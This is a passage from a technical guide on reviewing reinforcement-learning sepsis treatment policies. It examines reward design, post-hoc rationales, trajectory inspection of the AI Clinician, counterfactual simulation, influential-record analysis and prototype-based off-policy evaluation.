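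The researchers argue against two simpler designs. They consider a reward based only on death too noisy because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. They also tried having a language model read the patient's whole course, including the outcome, and assign credit to the steps it rated as crucial. In their dialysis task, the resulting policy matched clinicians' doses for survivors 51% of the time, against 66% for their own method. They attribute the poor result partly to hindsight, since a model shown that the patient died will link the death to earlier decisions.

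Checking the list of variables is worthwhile but covers only a small part of such a reward. The code also contains target ranges, weights and a price for treatment, and its overall form matters as well. In Xu and colleagues' design the reward at step *t* is

$$R_t=\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda\,C(a_t)$$

where Φ is a score for the patient's condition that shrinks with time, *C* is the amount of treatment and λ sets its price. The purpose is to reward improvement and discourage unnecessary drugs. If the learning algorithm uses the same discount factor γ, the total over a record of *T* steps is

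$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tR_t=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T)-\Phi(s_0,0)-\lambda\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tC(a_t)$$

All the scores between the first and the last cancel out. Two patients who arrive in the same condition, receive the same drugs and have the same readings at the end of equally long records therefore earn the same total, even if one was in shock for two days and the other for six hours. The researchers intended the shrinking score to favour early recovery, but under this formula it does so only when recovery also shortens the record. In a long record, the final condition counts for little and the penalty for treatment may dominate the total. Approving every variable on the list would not have given a clinician reason to notice these problems.

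A reviewing team can find such problems without reading the code. It can ask the developers to compute the total reward for pairs of invented patients who differ in one respect, such as the duration of shock or the number of days on a ventilator, and ask clinicians which patient should score higher. The team should test the reward used for evaluation in the same way. Xu and colleagues scored all their policies by importance sampling with a reward that another language model had generated, so a flaw in that reward would affect every comparison.

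### What explanations leave out

Developers often supply explanations to help with a review, but an explanation's usefulness depends on which part of the system it describes, and this is easy to get wrong. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, some recommendations came with a chart of five readings. The researchers had trained a separate classifier for each of the 750 states to predict whether a patient belonged to it, and the chart showed the readings that contributed most to that prediction. It therefore explained why the patient was in a particular state. It did not explain the dose, which came from a later step that used the estimated value of each treatment in that state.

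Some participants looked to the chart for the reason behind the recommended treatment. One could not see why a low level of urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors. The reading had only helped to assign the patient's state, so the chart held no answer. The researchers say they preferred this combination of methods partly because its charts looked more clinically sensible than those of the alternatives, so the charts' plausibility is weak evidence that they are accurate. Participants still rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart than with text alone, although they all saw the versions in the same order.

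A written rationale can be further removed from the decision. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, one language model proposes eight doses, some of which may be the same, and a separate numerical model picks the one with the highest estimated value. Another language model then writes a justification. It receives the chosen dose and up to four recent sets of readings, but not the numerical model's estimates. It learned the task from explanations that a language model wrote for doses clinicians had given. If the numerical model had picked a different dose, the second language model would have justified that one instead.

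The developers acknowledge this and do not present the text as an account of how the system chose the dose. Across 1,000 decisions, they found that the rationales mentioned shock more often when lactate was high and kidney trouble more often when creatinine was high. The text therefore fits the patient's readings, but we would expect the same of a well-written justification for the wrong dose. A team can test this by giving the rationale model a dose that the team's clinicians consider dangerous and checking whether the rationale sounds any less confident.

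Such a text can still point the reviewer to readings that they should check. In an example the developers constructed, the policy continues a high volume of fluid in a patient who has stable blood pressure and normal lactate and has already received a large amount of fluid, and an imagined reviewer cuts the dose to the lowest level. The readings shown next to the recommendation are enough to reveal the mismatch.

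To find out how a policy reached a dose, the team has to work with the policy itself, for example by changing one reading at a time to see when the recommendation changes. For the AI Clinician, the team can also ask for a short table showing the patient's state, the doses clinicians gave in that state, the number of patients who received each dose, and the model's estimated value for each dose. The algorithm used these figures to choose the dose.

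## Comparing simulated and actual patient courses

The value that a model assigns to a dose depends on what it predicts will happen to the patient afterwards. A team can examine those predictions using roll-outs, which are patient courses that the learned model simulates under a given policy. For the AI Clinician, a roll-out starts from a real patient's state. The program applies the policy's dose for that state, draws the next state at random using the probabilities in the transition table, and repeats this until the simulated patient reaches an end point (alive or dead at 90 days) or has gone through 20 steps. Because the draws are random, roll-outs from the same starting point differ, so a reviewer needs several.

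Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, built a review procedure on this. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its developers' public code, using 20,090 MIMIC-III admissions, and selected patients for whom the recommended dose or the predicted outcome looked extreme. They compared the roll-outs with the patients' charts and notes, then turned each oddity into a question they could answer from the whole dataset. While rebuilding the model, they also found that the code differed slightly from the published description. It used 47 variables per step instead of 48, and covered the period from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it, instead of 24 hours before to 48 hours after.

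### Selecting patients and running the roll-outs

One way to select patients is to look for recommended doses that are both rare and aggressive. For every state, Ji and colleagues calculated how often clinicians had chosen the recommended dose in the training records. In 15 states, clinicians had chosen it at most 1% of the time. For the ten most extreme of these, Ji and colleagues plotted the recommended dose beside the usual one, then picked a state in which the two were far apart.

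Patients in this state had nearly normal readings, apart from a slightly raised white cell count. Clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid over four hours, probably just enough to keep the drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The state occurred 632 times in the training records. Clinicians gave the common treatment 161 times and the recommended one 6 times. Ji and colleagues started their roll-outs at a step where a patient was in this state and received the common treatment.

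They also looked for patients whose predicted outcome was much better than the real one. For each patient in the test set, they simulated five roll-outs from the first recorded state and subtracted the actual reward from the average simulated reward. They averaged the difference over all patients who started in the same state and inspected patients from the states where it was largest. The patient they chose had died within 90 days, but all five of his roll-outs ended in survival.

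Five roll-outs are enough for clinicians to review but too few to estimate the mortality the model predicts. If the model gave a patient a 15% chance of dying, the patient would survive all five 44% of the time. Simulation takes very little compute, so a team can run several hundred roll-outs to calculate the predicted mortality and give the clinicians a few to read. The team should also check how many real patients started in the same state, because in a small group a few chance deaths can produce a large gap between predicted and actual mortality even when the model is right. A second set of roll-outs under the clinicians' own policy helps locate a fault. If these are also too optimistic, the problem lies in the simulated patients and not only in the recommended doses.

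For each selected patient, Ji and colleagues plotted vital signs, white cell count and doses on one time axis, and the five roll-outs started either at the beginning or partway along it. Each state is a cluster, so the plots could show only cluster medians for the simulated patients. The researchers therefore drew the real patient's course twice, once with the actual readings and once with the medians of the clusters the patient passed through. A reviewer can compare the two lines to see how much detail the clustering removes before attributing a course that looks too flat to the model.

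### A patient recovering from bypass surgery

The first patient had come to intensive care straight from coronary bypass surgery. About 8 hours into her stay, clinicians started fluids and a vasopressor. Radiology notes from around hour 12 record signs of fluid in her lungs. After 24 hours she was awake and breathing without the ventilator. Staff used diuretics to bring her back towards her pre-surgery weight. They also gave her beta blockers, which they would have been very unlikely to do if her circulation had been unstable. She went home in good condition five days after the operation.

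The roll-outs began 20 hours into the stay, when clinicians had already stopped or greatly reduced both treatments. The policy restarted both at larger doses. This would probably have made the patient worse, because she had signs of fluid in her lungs and her doctors would soon be removing fluid. There was also no sign in her readings that she needed blood pressure support.

The simulated response to vasopressors was also odd. These drugs act within about half an hour, and in the patient's real course her blood pressure rose in the step after a dose. In the roll-outs, it barely changed in the step after the drug was restarted. One simulated patient received 0.675 micrograms per kilogram per minute between hours 32 and 36, but the pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44. In two of the five roll-outs, the patient left intensive care within four hours, just after the drug was started, and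 in most of the five she left while still receiving it. In practice, staff would wean her off the drug and monitor her before she left.

The researchers also noted, but did not investigate, that two consecutive steps in her record were 20 hours apart, although the model treats every step as four hours long. A team should check how often this happens, since such gaps would distort the predicted speed of recovery.

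### A patient with lung cancer

The second patient arrived after collapsing. Doctors ruled out a heart attack. Imaging showed a large amount of fluid around his right lung and a mass in its lower lobe, which later proved to be stage IIIA lung cancer. The tumour had probably caused both the collapse and a pneumonia behind the blocked airway. A chest tube drained more than a litre of fluid, and he improved quickly. In intensive care he received antibiotics and vasopressors, which staff began to reduce after 44 hours. He still had cancer, and twelve days after the end of the data window, he, his family and his doctors agreed to stop aggressive treatment. He died soon afterwards.

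All five roll-outs ended in survival at 90 days. Two ended after four hours and another after 12, while the average intensive-care stay is 3.3 days. The policy had given little fluid or vasopressor, and Ji and colleagues judged that this treatment alone was very unlikely to change the course of the disease.

The notes also suggest that his doctors may already have been aiming for comfort during the recorded days. If so, a reward for survival misrepresents their goal. He stayed in the data because the AI Clinician's rule for excluding patients whose treatment had been withdrawn did not cover deaths this late.

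His death does not by itself show that the prediction was wrong. The model had no variable for cancer, so it predicted the outcome of a typical patient in his starting state, and most of those patients may well have lived. The team would need to compare predicted and actual mortality for everyone who started in that state. The early endings are easier to judge, because no treatment could have made him fit to leave within four hours.

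### Turning oddities into questions about the dataset

Ji and colleagues state that two patients prove nothing about the model. They used their observations of these patients to choose three questions to analyse in the full data: why roll-outs end early, why the policy favours unusual vasopressor doses, and why simulated patients leave while still on the drug.

To study the early endings, they simulated patients under the clinicians' own policy and compared the lengths of stay with those in the training records. The lengths should have matched, because both the transition table and the estimate of clinicians' behaviour came from those records. The recorded lengths formed a rough bell shape, with many stays cut off at the 20-step limit, but the simulation produced too many short stays, and the number of stays fell steadily as length increased. The developers' reply to their critics had compared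 only average lengths, which can match even when the distributions differ.

The cause was that the code cut any stay longer than 20 steps at step 20 and added an artificial transition to the patient's outcome at 90 days. Everyone still in intensive care at step 20 therefore appeared to leave then. Suppose, as an invented example, that the records contain 100 visits to a state, 80 of them before step 20 and 20 at step 20. The stay really ended after 4 of the 80 earlier visits, or 5%, but the code ends it after all 20 of the others. Because the transition table does not record the step number, it gives a 24% chance of leaving at every visit. If simulated patients remained in that state until they left intensive care, 56% would leave within three steps, compared with 14% at the true rate.

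Ji and colleagues confirmed the pattern in the real data. Before the twentieth step, the model's average probability of ending a stay was higher than the proportion of stays that actually ended. This error can conceal harm, because a simulated course that ends after four hours leaves no time for excess fluid to collect in the lungs. Developers could follow patients to their actual discharge. Alternatively, they could leave out the artificial transition when estimating how patients move between states, and account for the later outcome separately.

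The preference for unusual doses seems to come partly from small numbers. In the bypass patient's state, all 6 patients who had received the recommended dose survived, compared with 148 of the 161 who had received the usual one. The learning algorithm takes account of the higher survival rate but not of how few patients produced it. If true survival were 92% under both treatments, six patients in a row would survive with probability

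$$0.92^6\approx 0.61$$

so the perfect record would occur about 60% of the time by chance. Even if the recommended dose lowered survival to 61%, it would produce six survivors out of six about one time in twenty. The search for the best dose adds to the problem. With three rare doses, each given to six patients and each with a true survival of 92%, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 94%. Six patients is also only just above the developers' minimum of five.

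Other states show the same pattern. Ji and colleagues took the 100 states in which clinicians had least often chosen the dose the policy recommended. On average, clinicians gave that dose 6.4 times per state and the usual dose 154.5 times. These states account for 26.2% of all transitions in the training data. Clinicians usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the policy recommended one in 87, and in 49 the recommended dose was in the upper half of those recorded.

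Random choice could produce much of this apparently strong preference for vasopressors. In a typical state of this kind, 24 dose combinations differ from the usual choice, and 20 of them include a vasopressor, 10 at a large dose. An algorithm that picked one of the 24 at random would therefore recommend a vasopressor 83% of the time and a large dose 42% of the time. The observed figures are not far above these, though the comparison is rough because the five-patient minimum removes some combinations. Before looking for a clinical reason, a team should ask the developers to require more patients per dose, or to keep the policy closer to clinicians' choices, and see whether the preference remains.

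The third analysis counted survivors whose courses ended with a vasopressor running.

| Courses ending in survival | Any vasopressor in the last step | Large dose in the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Training records, ending in discharge (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Training records, cut at 20 steps (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Roll-outs from test patients | 52.8% | 31.2% |

The four-hour step is part of the explanation, because the data record only the highest vasopressor dose in each step. A patient who came off the drug early in the last step and then stayed stable looks the same as one who left while receiving it. Cutting off the records also contributes, since patients whose stays were cut off were more often still on the drug. Neither effect comes close to explaining the figure for the roll-outs. That figure also reflects the policy's heavier use of vasopressors, which leaves more simulated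 patients on them at any time. Roll-outs under the clinicians' policy would show how much of the difference comes from the model alone.

Ji and colleagues present the procedure as a cycle in which developers repair the set-up and repeat the inspection, but their study covers only one pass. That pass revealed faults that evaluation had missed, but not whether repairing them would have produced a sensible policy.

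### Replaying a patient's own course

An ordinary roll-out ignores everything that happened to the patient after its starting point. A clinician who has read the notes will want to know whether this particular patient would have lived under the policy. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, try to answer that question by treating the next state as a fixed function of three things:

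$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,u_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is all the variation that the state and the treatment do not explain. The method infers the values of $u_t$ that fit what happened at each step, then reruns the course with those values and the policy's doses. The simulated course is identical to the real one until the policy first departs from the clinicians' treatment. If a patient did worse than the model predicted, the unexplained variation behind that outcome carries over into the simulation.

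This also divides the policy's estimated advantage among individual patients. If $R_i$ is the reward that patient *i* actually received and $\tilde R_i$ the average over that patient's counterfactual courses, the estimated difference in value between the policy and the clinicians is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{policy}}-\hat V_{\mathrm{clinicians}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde R_i-R_i\right)$$

A reviewer can sort patients by the size of their term and start with those who contribute most.

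Oberst and Sontag tested the idea on simulated sepsis patients with four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and three treatments. One patient in five had diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate. They generated 1,000 courses under a nearly optimal policy that stood in for the clinicians, deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, and learned a new policy from the remaining data. The new policy scored higher than the old one under both weighted importance sampling and ordinary simulation from the learned model, but it did worse when they ran both policies in the original simulator.

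The counterfactual estimate was just as wrong on average, but the individual courses showed why. For about 10% of the patients, the model predicted discharge under the new policy although they had actually died. In one case the policy stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. The model had learned that patients usually go home if treatment stops when the other three signs are normal. This is true of most patients because low glucose is fairly rare. A reviewer with the full chart would see the glucose reading and recognise the danger. Oberst (2019) went on to apply the method to the AI Clinician's policy with real records in a master's thesis, *Counterfactual policy introspection using structural causal models*.

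### What the records cannot determine about one patient

Counterfactual simulation needs an assumption that no data can test. Suppose the survival rate is 50% with either of two doses. The same patients might survive whichever dose they get, or each dose might save exactly the patients the other would not. A patient who died on one dose would also have died on the other in the first case, but would have lived in the second. Even a randomised trial could not distinguish between these cases, because each patient receives only one dose.

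Oberst and Sontag restrict the possibilities with a condition that they call counterfactual stability. Let $p_j$ be the probability of next state *j* under the treatment given, and $p'_j$ its probability under the alternative. If the patient actually went to state *i*, the alternative could have led to a different state *j* only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j}>\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In other words, the change of treatment must have favoured *j* more than it favoured what really happened. Their model satisfies this condition by drawing one random number $g_j$ for each possible next state, from a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after Gumbel, and moving the patient to the state with the highest total:

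$$s_{t+1}=\arg\max_j\left(\log p_j+g_j\right)$$

To simulate the alternative, the program keeps only the sets of random numbers that would have produced the observed state and reuses them with the probabilities $p'_j$. In the example below, which uses probabilities from the paper, the patient received one treatment and went to state B.

| Next state | Treatment given | Alternative | Ratio | Counterfactual probability |
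|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| B (observed) | 25% | 25% | 1 | 77% |
| C | 30% | 25% | 0.83 | 0% |
| D | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 23% |

Stability rules out A and C. Under the Gumbel model, the patient then has a 77% chance of ending up in B and a 23% chance of ending up in D. But other causal models fit the same transition probabilities. Oberst and Sontag describe one in which this patient would certainly have ended up in C and another in which the patient would certainly have ended up in D. The model that leads to C violates stability, which is a reason to reject it based on common sense rather than evidence.

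Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate the range of probabilities across many causal models instead of choosing one model. They keep the stability assumption and add monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the alternative course, and an outcome that could have happened but did not cannot become more likely. For the example above, their formulas for known transition probabilities put the chance of B between 50% and 100%, which includes the Gumbel model's 77%, and the chance of D between 0% and 50%.

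The new part of the work also accounts for the fact that the transition probabilities are estimated from limited records. The program first calculates a confidence interval for every transition, then finds the lowest and highest counterfactual probabilities that any model within those intervals allows. It can also search for the smallest number of treatment changes that would have reached a chosen expected reward even in the worst case. This narrows a long course to one or two decisions worth a reviewer's attention, with some protection against an unlucky choice of causal model. In the tests, searches that used the Gumbel model often found too few changes, and policies based on it did worse under the least favourable causal model. On one small grid puzzle, they scored 227 on average, compared with 283 for policies based on the full probability ranges.

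All the tests used simulated environments, including the sepsis simulator from 2019, and much more data than a hospital is likely to have. On a 16-square grid with a true value of 333, Lally and colleagues obtained an average range of 183 to 398 from 10,000 courses. With a million courses, the range was 241 to 389, close to the 249 to 387 that remains when the transition probabilities are known exactly. The AI Clinician's transition table is far larger than the grid's, and Ji and colleagues had only about 20,000 admissions to fill it. Ranges for that model could be too wide to support many conclusions about a single patient, but knowing this would still be useful before anyone presents a counterfactual course as what would have happened. The method also assumes that developers know which transitions are possible, and Lally and colleagues leave unrecorded confounders to future work.

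When a simulation uses continuous readings instead of clusters, it can look more certain than it is. *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that an observed transition determines the unexplained part exactly. If a model predicts a blood pressure of 65 after the dose given and the actual reading is 60, the simplest version of the method applies the same difference of 5 to other doses. If the model predicts 72 under another dose, the counterfactual reading is therefore 67. Each sequence of doses then produces a single course with no spread. The researchers used intensive-care records to search for a few dose changes that would have improved a patient's course, so that clinicians could inspect those steps by hand. Their method also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Even then, two such models can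 in general fit unlimited data equally well and still disagree about an individual. The experiments used a narrower class of models, in which each reading has its own unexplained part and this disagreement cannot occur. A reviewer who is shown a single course should ask which of these assumptions produced it.

### Simulators that generate the patient record

Newer simulators generate the patient record itself. *EHR-MPC* converts the records of 36,930 intensive-care patients at eight hospitals into sequences of codes for measurements, drugs, transfers and the passing of each four-hour interval. A network of the kind used in language models learns to predict each code from those before it. To simulate a treatment, the program inserts the codes for the drug, and the network generates the codes that follow. At each decision, the system simulates several candidate treatments, scores the resulting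 courses against a goal that clinicians can choose at that point, and recommends the first dose of the best one. It repeats this when new data arrive, rather than following a fixed policy.

Trajectory inspection suits such a system because every recommendation comes with the roll-outs that led to it. The team should also ask for the roll-outs of the rejected treatments. It can identify rare treatments from the probability that the network assigns to each drug code given the patient's history, since there are no clusters in which to count rare doses. A very low probability indicates that similar patients seldom received the treatment. To find predictions that are too favourable, the team can take patients who were not in the training data, simulate their courses from the end of the first day, and compare the simulations with what happened.

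One new check covers treatments that the network adds itself. The network generates later orders in the way that clinicians in the records placed them, so a simulated patient may improve because of an antibiotic or another drug that was not part of the recommendation. The network also predicted medications better than any other codes. Its first guess was right for 54.8% of them, against 27.2% for laboratory results, vital signs and orders. A roll-out might therefore combine a convincing pattern of care with much less reliable physiology.

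The developers tested the response to treatment by inserting between 1 and 20 codes for a drug into the records of patients with serious organ failure, then predicting mortality from the simulated next day. With steroids, predicted mortality was 38% for one code, 41% for four and 12% for twenty. With vasopressors, it rose from 49% to 73% at ten codes and fell back to 52% at twenty. With antibiotics, it moved between 41% and 54% without a trend. The developers call the steroid result a consistent decrease and treat the test as support for using the simulator to choose treatments. But the use of steroids in sepsis remains contested after more than 60 randomised trials, so a clinician would have reason to doubt that they cut mortality by two-thirds. The rise with vasopressors would make sense if the network had learned that sicker patients get more of the drug, but the fall after ten codes has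 no obvious explanation.

The system outperformed a conventional learned policy inside its own simulator. To check whether it was exploiting errors in that simulator, the developers planned treatments with a version of the network saved 40% of the way through training and scored the results with a later version. The advantage remained, and they conclude that the system was not exploiting errors, but the test rules out only errors that the two versions do not share. Both learned from the same records, so both would reproduce the same confounding. The developers acknowledge elsewhere that confounding may lead to unreliable simulated courses for treatments poorly represented in the data, which is where a reviewer most needs the simulation.

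### Where the comparison fails

Many learned policies have no transition model. The neural network that Lu and colleagues studied, for example, does not predict the patient's next readings, so it cannot simulate a patient's course by itself. The team can still look for rare and aggressive doses, and it can pair the policy with a separately trained simulator. An odd course may then result from an error in the simulator, and the team can learn little from a sensible course about how the policy chose the dose, since the policy never used the simulator's predictions.

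The evidence for trajectory inspection is also thin. It consists of two patients whom one team of four, including one physician, chose and interpreted. Nobody measured whether other clinicians would have noticed the same oddities or how many they would have found in ordinary courses. Both cases came from searches for extremes, so estimating how often the policy goes wrong would require random sampling. The reviewers also knew how each stay had ended, and knowing about a cancer diagnosed only after the roll-out began makes it easy to call a prediction of survival absurd.

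The most serious difficulty is that a simulated course can look normal and still be wrong. Suppose the records omit some sign of severity, and most patients who received little vasopressor did not have that sign. A roll-out for a severely ill patient on a low dose might then show blood pressure rising over two days, lactate falling and a discharge on day four. Many real patients recover this way, so a physician would have no reason to object. In Oberst and Sontag's simulation, the three vital signs that the model tracked also failed to reveal the error. The reviewer could spot it because the glucose reading was still on the chart. If nobody had measured glucose, the predicted discharge would have passed as a good result.

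## Checking the patient records behind a value estimate

Roll-outs test what a model predicts. A favourable value estimate also depends on what happened to particular patients in the records, and clinicians can read those records. In the 2018 evaluation on MIMIC-III described earlier, only about 25 patients had any weight, so an intensivist could have read all their charts. When hundreds or thousands of patients contribute, the team needs a way to choose which charts to read.

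### Finding the records that move the estimate

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, rank records by influence. The influence of record *j* is the change in the value estimate when the analyst removes that record:

$$I_j=\hat V_{-j}-\hat V,\qquad \tilde I_j=\frac{|I_j|}{|\hat V|}$$

Here $\hat V$ is the estimate from all the records and $\hat V_{-j}$ is the estimate without record *j*. Under importance sampling, a record is a patient's whole trajectory, because the method weights whole trajectories. In other methods, a record is a single transition (a state, the treatment, the reward and the next state). The researchers show a clinician any record whose relative influence $\tilde I_j$ exceeds 5%.

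Repeating the whole evaluation once per record would take too long on a large dataset, but exact formulas give the same answer. For weighted importance sampling, with *W* the sum of all the weights, the influence is

$$I_j=\frac{w_j}{W-w_j}\left(\hat V-R_j\right)$$

A patient is therefore influential if the weight is a large part of the total and the reward is far from the estimate.

The researchers mostly used fitted Q-evaluation, in a version that estimates the value of a treatment in a given state by averaging over recorded cases of the same treatment in similar states. Each case contributes its reward $r_j$ plus the discounted value $\gamma\hat q'_j$ of what followed. If *n* cases enter an average $\hat q$, removing case *j* shifts it by

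$$\frac{\hat q-(r_j+\gamma\hat q'_j)}{n-1}$$

so a case with few similar cases around it has more influence. The shift also changes the value of every earlier state from which patients could arrive here. The evaluation already produces a matrix that gives the contribution of each recorded reward to each estimated value, and a shift in a later value has the same effect as a shift in a reward. The analyst can therefore look up the effect in the matrix. Computing all the influences takes less work than the original estimate.

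### One late entry

In an invented example, each patient has one treatment decision, and the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death. Five patients received what the policy recommends, which is no vasopressor for all five.

| Patient | Weight | Reward | Influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +100 | −80.0 | 100% |
| B | 4 | +100 | −1.7 | 2% |
| C | 3 | −100 | +11.5 | 14% |
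| D | 2 | −100 | +7.5 | 9% |
| E | 1 | +100 | −0.4 | 0.5% |

The estimate is 80, which corresponds to 10% mortality. Patient A has this weight because A was in shock, and clinicians withhold the drug from only one such patient in 40. A reviewer finds in A's nursing notes that staff started a vasopressor at once, but someone entered it under the next time step. After the correction, A's treatment no longer matches the policy, so A's weight is zero and the estimate falls to 0, or 50% mortality. The effective sample size of 1.5 would also have been a warning, but the team could not have used it to identify which chart to open. Patients C and D also exceed the 5% threshold, although nothing is wrong with their records.

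Removing one record at a time can miss an error that several records share. With two patients like A, the estimate is 89 and each has a relative influence of 10%. With ten, the estimate is 98 and each has an influence of 0.3%, so the method flags none of them. If a ward habitually enters infusions late, those records could therefore produce the whole estimate without being flagged. The team can guard against this by also removing records in groups, for example by ward, year or charting system.

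It makes more sense to set the threshold as a percentage of the difference in value between the learned policy and the clinicians' policy, since that is the figure the team wants to rely on. A 5% change in the AI Clinician's estimate of 84.5 is 4.2 points, but this is 15% of the policy's lead over the clinicians. If the estimate is close to zero, as it can be with rewards of ±100, almost every record exceeds a threshold based on the estimate alone.

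### What an intensivist concluded about the flagged records

Gottesman and colleagues tried the method on MIMIC-III patients with low blood pressure. They used 346 stays to build a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The reward depended mainly on the next blood pressure reading. Six transitions exceeded the threshold, and the paper reports an intensivist's verdict on two of them.

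In one transition, the patient's blood pressure had dropped sharply but staff gave no treatment. This transition alone changed the estimate by 29%. The surrounding readings showed stable pressure, normal urine output and an alert patient, so the intensivist concluded that the low reading was either a measurement error or a brief dip of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced it with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, and reran the evaluation, the transition was no longer influential. In the other transition, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure suddenly worsened, but the record shows no fluids until the next step. The intensivist attributed this to a wrong time stamp. When the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition also fell below the threshold for influence.

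Both explanations are plausible, but the data would look the same if staff had really been slow to respond. A brief, harmless dip is not an error, and such dips would also occur with the policy in use, so there is a case for keeping the reading. The team should check the original chart where possible and report the estimate with and without each correction. It should also hide from reviewers whether a record raises or lowers the estimate, because people look harder for mistakes in unwelcome data.

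The evidence is slight because only one physician, who had also advised on preparing the data, judged two records, and the paper gives no verdict on the other four. The policy was also easy to evaluate because it recommended whatever clinicians had most often done for the 50 most similar patients. A policy that departs further from practice would have fewer similar cases to draw on, so its value estimate would depend more heavily on individual records.

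Some estimates can be rejected without a clinician. An influential transition may lead to a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy would give next. The records then cannot support the estimate, however typical the transition looks. In a simulation of chemotherapy, the error was 38% for a dataset with such transitions and below 1% for one with no influential transitions. Two other datasets needed judgement. The error was 8% when the influential transitions showed a typical response to treatment and 23% when they were extreme outliers.

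A patient's influence on the value estimate also depends on the evaluation method. When Gottesman and colleagues applied three versions of importance sampling to the same simulated data, each version had a different set of five most influential patients. A team that changes its estimator therefore has to select the charts for review again.

### Comparing patients with a few real cases

Reviewing influential records shows what the estimate is most sensitive to, but those records may come from unusual patients. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson (2021) give an overview of the whole dataset by comparing every patient with a few real past patients, called prototypes. They use these comparisons to estimate the behaviour policy, whose probabilities are the denominators of the importance weights.

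A neural network converts a patient's history *h* into a point $e(h)$ and does the same for ten prototype histories. The training procedure picks prototypes that differ from one another and lie close to many other patients. The similarity between the patient and prototype *j* is

$$s_j(h)=\exp\left(-\lVert e(h)-e(h_j)\rVert^2\right)$$

which is 1 for an identical point and approaches 0 as the distance grows. The model keeps the two highest similarities, sets the rest to zero, and estimates the probability of each dose as

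$$\hat\pi_b(a\mid h)=\frac{\exp\left(c_a+\sum_j B_{aj}s_j(h)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(c_{a'}+\sum_j B_{a'j}s_j(h)\right)}$$

The learned number $B_{aj}$ is positive if clinicians tend to give dose *a* to patients who resemble prototype *j*, and negative if they tend to avoid it. An expert can look at the prototype's heart rate, blood pressure, organ failure score and treatment over time, and compare the policy's dose with the doses clinicians usually give such patients.

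Matsson and Johansson applied this approach to a rebuilt AI Clinician and to the policy of giving no drugs, both of which appeared to outperform clinicians on MIMIC-III. Clinicians had treated one patient, Prototype 3, aggressively, probably for severe sepsis. Because clinicians seldom leave such patients untreated, a physician can see from this patient's course why the value estimate for the no-drug policy is biased. Komorowski and colleagues had explained this bias to their critics.

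The prototypes also revealed problems with the AI Clinician's estimate. Prototype 7 was a fairly healthy patient who received little treatment. Clinicians usually give such patients nothing, but the policy recommends fluids, so the few who received fluids get large weights. For patients like prototypes 6 and 9, the policy recommends a moderate fluid dose with a low vasopressor dose. Clinicians never gave such patients this combination, so the estimate contains no information about it.

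The method can divide the estimated value in the same way. If a patient's similarity is 0.6 to prototype 7 and 0.2 to prototype 9, the patient counts three quarters towards prototype 7 and one quarter towards prototype 9. For patients like prototype 9, the AI Clinician's estimated value was higher than the clinicians' at the first time step but lower two steps later. By then, the AI Clinician had a slight advantage for patients like prototype 6, but the data do not cover the dose it recommended for them, so a team should not count that advantage in the policy's favour.

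The simpler model predicts clinicians' doses somewhat less well. It was right for 57% of decisions, compared with 62% for an ordinary network that also uses the full history. Small errors in these probabilities multiply over a long course of treatment. In a sepsis simulator with courses of 15 steps and rewards of ±1, a simpler prototype model that looks only at the latest state gave value estimates that were wrong by 0.46 on average, compared with 0.40 for a similar network without prototypes. On this scale, an error of 0.40 is about 20 percentage points of mortality. Using prototypes therefore adds little to the error that importance sampling makes anyway.

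Matsson and Johansson interpreted the prototypes themselves, so clinicians might read them differently. The network learns to predict treatment, so it can represent two patients as similar because clinicians treat them alike, even if one is much more likely to die. Reviewers should see several patients near each prototype, including some who died, before they accept it as typical.

### Asking experts about treatments that patients did not receive

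If clinicians never gave the recommended dose, reading more charts won't show what it would have done. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking experts to predict the result. Each prediction, called a counterfactual annotation, is a number on the same scale as the reward.

Adding the predictions to the dataset as extra patients gives wrong value estimates. Suppose that half of all patients have a reward of 1 and half have a reward of 0, whatever treatment they receive. The records contain one patient of each kind, and an expert correctly predicts that the first would also have had a reward of 1 under the other treatment. If this prediction is added as a third patient, patients with a reward of 1 appear twice as common as those with a reward of 0. The estimate for a policy that gives the first patient the other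 treatment becomes 2/3, although every policy has a true value of 1/2.

Tang and Wiens avoid this by dividing each patient's single unit of weight between the actual outcome and the predictions. For a patient in state *s* who received treatment *a* and had reward *r*, with prediction $g^{\tilde a}$ for each alternative $\tilde a$, the estimate is

$$\hat v=w^a\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(a\mid s)}\,r+\sum_{\tilde a\ne a}w^{\tilde a}\frac{\pi_e(\tilde a\mid s)}{\pi_{b^+}(\tilde a\mid s)}\,g^{\tilde a}$$

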